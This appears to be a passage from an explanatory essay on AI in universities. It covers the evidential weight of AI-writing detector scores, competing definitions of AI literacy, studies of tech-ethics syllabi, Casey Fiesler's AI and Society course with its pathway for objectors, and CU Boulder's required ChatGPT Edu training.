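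Researchers can be sure a person wrote a text only if it is old or if they watched the person write it. Bassett and colleagues object that students who now read AI text every day may be picking up its habits, so essays from before ChatGPT may not resemble what honest students write today. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, show how difficult this is to check. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the abstracts they tested from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of the recent authors had surely used AI, but nobody knows how many, so nobody can say how many flags were mistakes. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts, which could mean that theologians use AI more or that their prose looks more like AI's.

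### Whether a score is evidence

Bassett and colleagues want universities to stop using AI detectors. Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, so they must show that misconduct is more likely than not. Bassett and colleagues argue that a detector score cannot meet that standard because no one knows how much student work is AI-written.

This argument was stronger when false positives were common. A flag is more likely right than wrong when a detector flags more AI-written essays than human ones. If it catches 80% of AI-written essays and flags 1% of human ones, that happens when a little over 1% of the essays are AI-written. If it flags only 0.01% of human essays, the threshold drops to about one essay in 8,000. A teacher can be confident that AI-written essays are more common than that without knowing the exact rate.

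Their other argument is stronger. A doctor can follow up a positive test with a biopsy, but no examination of a finished essay settles who wrote it, so a university can never check a detector's error rate on its own students. Looking for supposed signs of AI, such as the word "delve", only repeats what the detector has already done. They compare agreement among several detectors to a consensus of phrenologists, because the programs may share flaws. That comparison is too harsh on software that can pass a test of 9,687 documents, but they are right that two detectors with similar training don't provide independent evidence.

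Others would keep a limited role for detectors. Turnitin, which sells one, advises against relying on its score alone to accuse a student, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. Karr and colleagues say a score should be, at most, one input alongside drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the student's own explanation. In *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), however, a Boise State University committee accepted that detectors may occasionally prompt useful reflection but did not think this justified adopting them or using their output as evidence of misconduct.

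In practice, the two sides are closer than they sound. Bassett and colleagues describe a detector score as a flag that may warrant further investigation, though they deny that any combination of such flags could make misconduct more likely than not. They also accept that a student's inability to discuss their own work can be strong evidence of misconduct. The two sides still disagree about whether to use software to choose which students have to explain themselves.

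That choice burdens students even when they are cleared. A flagged student may have to show an already suspicious teacher drafts that nobody had said to keep. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* draws on interviews with a dozen students and 11 teachers, and describes undergraduates taking time-consuming steps to defend their work. Teachers can avoid this by talking to every student about their essay as part of the assignment. Bassett and colleagues approve of such conversations because they test whether the student has learned the material, so a poor answer is a matter for grading.

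### Whether better accuracy would be enough

By the standard Fiesler set in 2023, a detector that almost never flags an honest student but misses a third of AI-written work makes the right kind of mistake. Bassett and colleagues disagree. They imagine a detector with no false positives that correctly flags 23 of 50 reports but misses 11 others that AI wrote entirely. They would still consider it unreliable, because those 11 students receive grades for work they didn't do. By Fiesler's standard, that is the lesser problem, since all 16 honest students keep their grades. However, students who try to evade detectors often succeed, so the penalties tend to fall on those who did not try.

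Her 2026 statement is stricter. If false positives are unacceptable, even a rate of one in 10,000 is too high for a detector's score to decide a case. Applied that strictly, the principle would rule out almost any way of judging students, because teachers make mistakes too. The admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues also guessed which essays AI had written, from a set that was meant to be half human and half AI. Of the essays they suspected, GPTZero classified only about 68% as AI-generated. A school that gives up its detector but lets teachers act on their hunches may falsely accuse more students. Fiesler avoids both risks because she doesn't base grades on whether a student or an AI wrote the sentences.

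More accurate detectors also don't help a student who used AI in a way the teacher allowed. Karr and colleagues had a language model rewrite human-written abstracts to improve the prose. After the rewriting, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues treat the rewriting as a stand-in for permitted editing, although the prompt asked for more than grammar corrections. But *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) similarly found that detectors flagged too many peer reviewers who had followed the rules.

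AI did produce some of the wording in these cases, so the flags aren't strictly false positives. But as with a false positive, the student is accused over work that deserved its grade. A detector more sensitive to traces of AI could make this worse. Only the teacher's rules determine whether those traces matter, and a detector's score doesn't show what the student asked the AI to do.

Fiesler's priority has a weakness, because missed cheating can also hurt deserving students. If a teacher grades on a curve, or a scholarship goes to the best essay, an honest student may lose out to one who used AI. This is less of a concern in courses without such competition.

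Her approach also depends on what the course teaches. She noted in January 2026 that her policy was for a class that does not teach writing. In a class that does, a teacher who grades only the finished essay could give an A to something ChatGPT wrote, so the teacher would need to see some of the writing process.

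## Teaching AI literacy and AI ethics

A teacher who neither bans AI nor polices it relies on students to know enough about it to use it well or decide not to use it. This knowledge is usually called AI literacy. People disagree about what it includes, particularly whether it requires using AI as well as understanding it.

In *AI Ethics for Everyone* (2026), a talk for the National Center for Women and Information Technology (NCWIT), Fiesler argued that AI literacy should mean knowing "how these systems work and what their impacts are", not how to use AI. Many people who will never build AI can learn enough about it to criticize it. She connected this definition to a complaint that teachers and companies in computing both tend to treat ethics as a specialty, or "someone else's job". She thinks this division follows older, often gendered hierarchies of what counts as computing and who belongs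 in it. She wants ethics to be a core competency that educators, professionals and students all share.

### Whether literacy includes skill

Other definitions of AI literacy do include skill. *Conceptualizing AI Literacy* (Ng et al., 2021) reviews earlier research and lists four parts: knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating with it, and ethical issues. Western Carolina University (2026) describes an optional course for the University of North Carolina System with similar aims. Students learn to explain how generative AI works, identify its benefits and challenges, check its output for errors and bias, and demonstrate their own skills in academic, professional and creative settings. Fiesler's definition covers the first three aims but not the last, which a student who refused to use AI could not meet.

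The main argument for including skill in using AI is that graduates will need it at work. Averie Dow, a senior in information science, says in CU Boulder's *If you generate it…* that students can't pretend AI doesn't exist, or they will enter a workplace "where you're the only one who can't use it". Kaeden Stander, a master's student in the same department, follows the no-AI rule in his philosophy courses but considers it unrealistic and asks why a university would put people behind when they should be ahead.

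These are students' expectations, not hiring data, and Stander founded a company whose product generates content with AI. Still, language models can finish a day's programming work, so it is hard to tell future programmers that using them is optional.

Skill with a particular chatbot may not last, though. A student who learned in 2023 how to phrase requests so that ChatGPT invented fewer references had little use for that skill by 2026, but still had the same reason to check references. Robin Burke, who teaches machine learning in Fiesler's department, spends much of his course on techniques other than deep learning, which is behind today's chatbots, because "not every problem needs the biggest hammer". He thinks students see the alternatives only if they know how the tools work. Someone who is very good at using ChatGPT may not notice that a much simpler program would do the job.

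Fiesler's definition, like her autocomplete comparison, doesn't help people tell which tasks a model does well, which they mostly learn by trying. Someone who learned in 2023 how ChatGPT works but didn't use it afterward could describe the mechanism correctly and still badly underestimate what the models could do three years later.

Her definition makes the most sense for people who have AI used on them. A job applicant whose résumé goes through an AI screening system needs to know what it can get wrong and whom to complain to, not how to write a prompt. Fiesler told CU Boulder in April 2026 that everyone needs to understand AI to decide how to engage with it "or just how to exist around it". Most students will be users at some times and applicants at others, so they need both kinds of knowledge. Fiesler doesn't argue in her talk against teaching prompt writing and other practical skills.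 Her definition matters more when a university must choose which kind of knowledge to make compulsory.

### What ethics courses covered before ChatGPT

Fiesler's complaint that ethics is treated as "someone else's job" has some basis in her research, which began well before ChatGPT. *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020) analyzed 115 syllabi from university courses on technology ethics. Instructors had contributed the syllabi to a public collection, so the sample probably overrepresents teachers who are active on social media. The topics varied a great deal, and "ethics" could mean privacy, bias, a particular philosophical theory or the duties of a profession.

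The same three researchers looked more closely at AI in *More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020). They took the AI courses from that collection and added others from a survey of 20 leading American computer science programs, for a total of 31 courses on AI ethics and 20 technical courses that mentioned ethics. Two researchers read the schedules, reading lists and course descriptions, agreed on a set of categories, and counted how many courses covered each.

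Bias appeared in 87% of the 31 ethics courses, automation and robots in 71%, and law and policy in 55%. Privacy was an explicit topic in only 32%, although it also came up under other headings. Nearly half the courses covered philosophy or morality, but only two named a traditional theory such as utilitarianism. Many instructors assigned news stories, including reports on COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Only one course mentioned accessibility for disabled people, and almost none covered environmental impact.

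Only 12% of the technical courses in the original survey mentioned ethics. Most of those put it in the last two classes of the term, where it would be lost if the course fell a week behind. One listed it as a topic for discussion "if time allows", which gave the paper its title.

Technical courses that covered ethics mostly focused on bias, fairness and privacy, and Garrett and colleagues suspected that many treated these as mathematical concepts. A class might, for example, teach students to make a hiring model's error rate the same for men and women. That is useful, but students could learn it without asking whether an employer should use the model at all. Garrett and colleagues suggest building social questions into existing assignments so that ethics doesn't compete with technical material for class time.

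A syllabus records what an instructor planned, and a teacher may discuss ethics without listing it. For some of the technical courses, the researchers had only a short description, and they did not claim that either group was typical. But a topic that comes up only in the final week looks like an extra to students, even if the teacher didn't intend that.

Making ethics everyone's job also means relying on people who don't feel able to teach it. *Teaching Ethics in Computing* (Noelle Brown, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a later review that Fiesler co-authored, found that computing instructors often lack training in ethics and feel unqualified. Some critics think the subject needs philosophers and other specialists. Only 23 of the 100 papers it reviewed mentioned involving an expert from outside computing.

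The review argues that computing teachers already know more ethics than they realize. Checking whether an algorithm's assumptions hold, testing for vulnerabilities and being honest about the limits of a test are all professional duties, and they require technical knowledge. This argument works well for an individual programmer's decisions, but less well for questions about a whole industry, such as who should own the work used to train a model. The review acknowledges that no single instructor or course can cover the full range. Even if all computing teachers share responsibility for ethics, they may still need colleagues who specialize in it.

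### Whether the teaching changes what people do

Garrett and colleagues wrote that once people who build technology see ethical thinking as an essential part of technical practice, they will "inevitably" think critically about what they are building. Syllabi cannot support this claim because they do not show what students learned or what they did afterward.

For the 2024 review, which first appeared online in November 2023, the researchers searched 12,844 publications on computing education, going back to 1970, for any form of the word "ethics". They kept the 100 papers that described a specific example of teaching ethics in higher education. Two researchers independently read and labelled every paper, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

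Only 41 of the papers explained what they meant by ethics. Sixty-nine evaluated the teaching in some way, counting those that only discussed students' course evaluations. Most relied on course evaluations, surveys or instructors' reflections to assess whether students liked the class, had become more interested in ethics or felt more aware of social issues. Brown and colleagues found very few attempts to measure what students had learned about ethics rather than what they said about it.

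Students can enjoy an ethics class and report greater awareness without changing how they later build, for example, a hiring model. According to the review, it is unclear how ethics classes relate to the dilemmas people meet in professional settings such as internships. Studying this would be difficult because researchers would have to follow graduates into their jobs and separate the effect of a class from the effect of pressure from a manager to meet a deadline.

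The review covers only education publications from the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in the field. It stops in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show whether courses on generative AI do any better. Still, its findings mean that Fiesler's case for teaching ethics to everyone rests mainly on the argument that people need this knowledge, with little evidence so far that courses change how they behave.

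### A course for enthusiasts and objectors

In spring 2026, Fiesler piloted a course at Boulder called AI and Society. It covers what AI is, how it developed and where it may be going, including how generative AI works and what its limitations are. It also covers the effects of AI on jobs, creativity, the environment and learning, and spends a good deal of time on current events. Environmental impact is now one of the main topics, though it was nearly missing from the syllabi she studied in 2020.

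The pilot was an upper-level special topics course, but it was due to become an introductory course, INFO 1511, in fall 2026. Fiesler expected most of its students to come from other majors. This fits her argument to NCWIT, because a course only for future engineers would leave criticism of AI to the people who build it.

Fiesler said in April that one of her goals was for students to develop "their own personal values and boundaries" about whether and how to use generative AI. The course is both for students who love these tools and for those who avoid them.

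Fiesler's plan for reaching that goal, described in Bluesky posts from October 2025, included a semester-long journal in which students compare tasks done with and without AI. As in her 2023 suggestion that students criticize a ChatGPT draft, they judge the quality of the text, but they also reflect on their own experience. A student might write one cover letter alone and another with ChatGPT, then record how long each took, which was better, and which felt like their own work.

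Fiesler calls students who object to using AI at all "conscientious objectors". She created the Alternative Engagement Pathway to give them substitute assignments, in which they analyze how other people use AI. She told CU Boulder that she did this because an ethical objection to using AI shouldn't keep anyone out of the class. She wanted the course to suit both enthusiasts, who ought to look at AI more critically, and critics, who still "need to learn how it works".

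Students' objections are understandable, since developers trained language models on large amounts of copyrighted creative work and Fiesler's college prepares students for careers in journalism, advertising and design. It would make little sense for a course on AI ethics to force students to act against their ethical views before they could discuss them.

She also worried, understandably, about workload. If the alternative takes longer than the journal, students who object on principle have to do more work. If it is much shorter, some students will claim an objection just to do less. The teacher also has to design and grade two sets of assignments, which may be manageable in a pilot but is harder in a large introductory course.

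### What an observer can learn

Whether the pathway works depends on what students are supposed to learn. An objector can learn from a lecture, like everyone else, how a language model produces a sentence. Objectors can also learn much of the criticism of these models without using one. Bryan Semaan, who chairs Fiesler's department, has students in his class on race and technology put their essay question to ChatGPT before they write. He finds that the answer tends not to reflect experiences his students have had. An objector could do nearly all of this exercise with a classmate's printout, because the useful comparison is between the answer and the student's own life.

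The journal is harder to replace. Someone who uses AI for a month may notice that they have stopped checking its answers, or that they now turn to it before thinking for themselves. An observer who interviews a classmate about this will hear only what the classmate noticed and is willing to admit. An observer also can't test a hunch by changing the question and trying again, which is how many people discover where a model fails.

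Dow's experience is some evidence that first-hand use matters. She arrived at college "as an A.I. hater, almost", and when an instructor assigned ChatGPT, she was the only person in the class who had never used it. She now sees advantages in using it responsibly. But she credits her classes' discussions of what the tool can do, what it does badly and what is wrong with it, and students who object to the tool can take part in those too.

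A student who writes a letter alone and then writes it again with AI has already done the thinking once, so AI will seem to make the task faster and easier than it does. The student also knows which version is which, while an observer has the advantage of being able to judge the quality of both before finding out which one involved AI. Fiesler's students might learn more from combining the two assignments than from doing them separately.

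If a student who objects to using AI chooses which examples to analyze, they may pick the most embarrassing failures and finish the course with their opinion unchanged. A fairer set would include ordinary uses and some that went well. The teacher should also draw on AI use that has already happened, because having a classmate generate new examples would consume more of the energy that some students object to.

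An observer can't acquire practical skill. The pathway would therefore leave a student only partly literate by the North Carolina course's standard, but it need not leave any gap by Fiesler's. Her definition makes the pathway defensible as an equal alternative. A course that promised employers fluent users of AI could excuse objectors from the work but could not honestly certify that they had met the same aims.

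The pilot doesn't appear to have any published results. Fiesler's statements describe what she hopes students will gain, and students who choose an elective on AI and society are probably more interested than most. A useful evaluation would compare how well journal writers and objectors did on the same task at the end of term, such as judging an unfamiliar AI product and its marketing. It would also record whether any students had changed their minds, in either direction.

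### The training that comes with ChatGPT Edu

Most Boulder students will never take Fiesler's course, but anyone who wants an account under the university's ChatGPT Edu agreement must first complete training. The original version, from spring 2026, covered privacy, data protection and appropriate use, and took 30 minutes, according to CU Boulder. The university promised to revise it before students received access, in consultation with an enlarged steering committee that included faculty and staff governance. By August, students and employees had separate training courses.

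According to CU Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu* page, the required training introduces responsible use, privacy, the limitations of AI-generated content and the university's policies. The part on limitations overlaps with what Fiesler teaches. The listed topics do not include how AI systems work or how they affect jobs, creative work and the environment.

CU Boulder offers a course closer to Fiesler's definition of AI literacy. AI Literacy Foundations, first designed for faculty and staff with little experience of AI, covers how generative AI works, its strengths and limitations, and the ethics of using it. But the course is optional, and the university tells students that it does not replace the required training, which covers the rules for using the university's AI product.

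Outside reports have made the requirement sound more ambitious than it is. In *CU Gave 4 Campuses ChatGPT Edu*, Goryachev (2026) wrote that all four Colorado campuses now require an AI literacy course, and interpreted this as a claim about what students should know. That description is closer to the truth at the Colorado Springs campus (UCCS), which has required the course AI Literacy at UCCS since August 11. Employees who already had accounts had until September 25 to complete it or lose access. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026) observed that this makes literacy part of setting up an account.

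There is a reasonable case for short training of this kind. It can reach tens of thousands of people, and students should know the privacy rules before they paste a friend's medical history into a chatbot. Fiesler's course could not reach that many people or teach them the rules that early.

But because the training is a condition of getting an account, it reaches only people who want one. Students who keep using a personal ChatGPT account can skip it, as can students who object to AI and never ask for access, even though they will still apply for jobs where software reads the applications.
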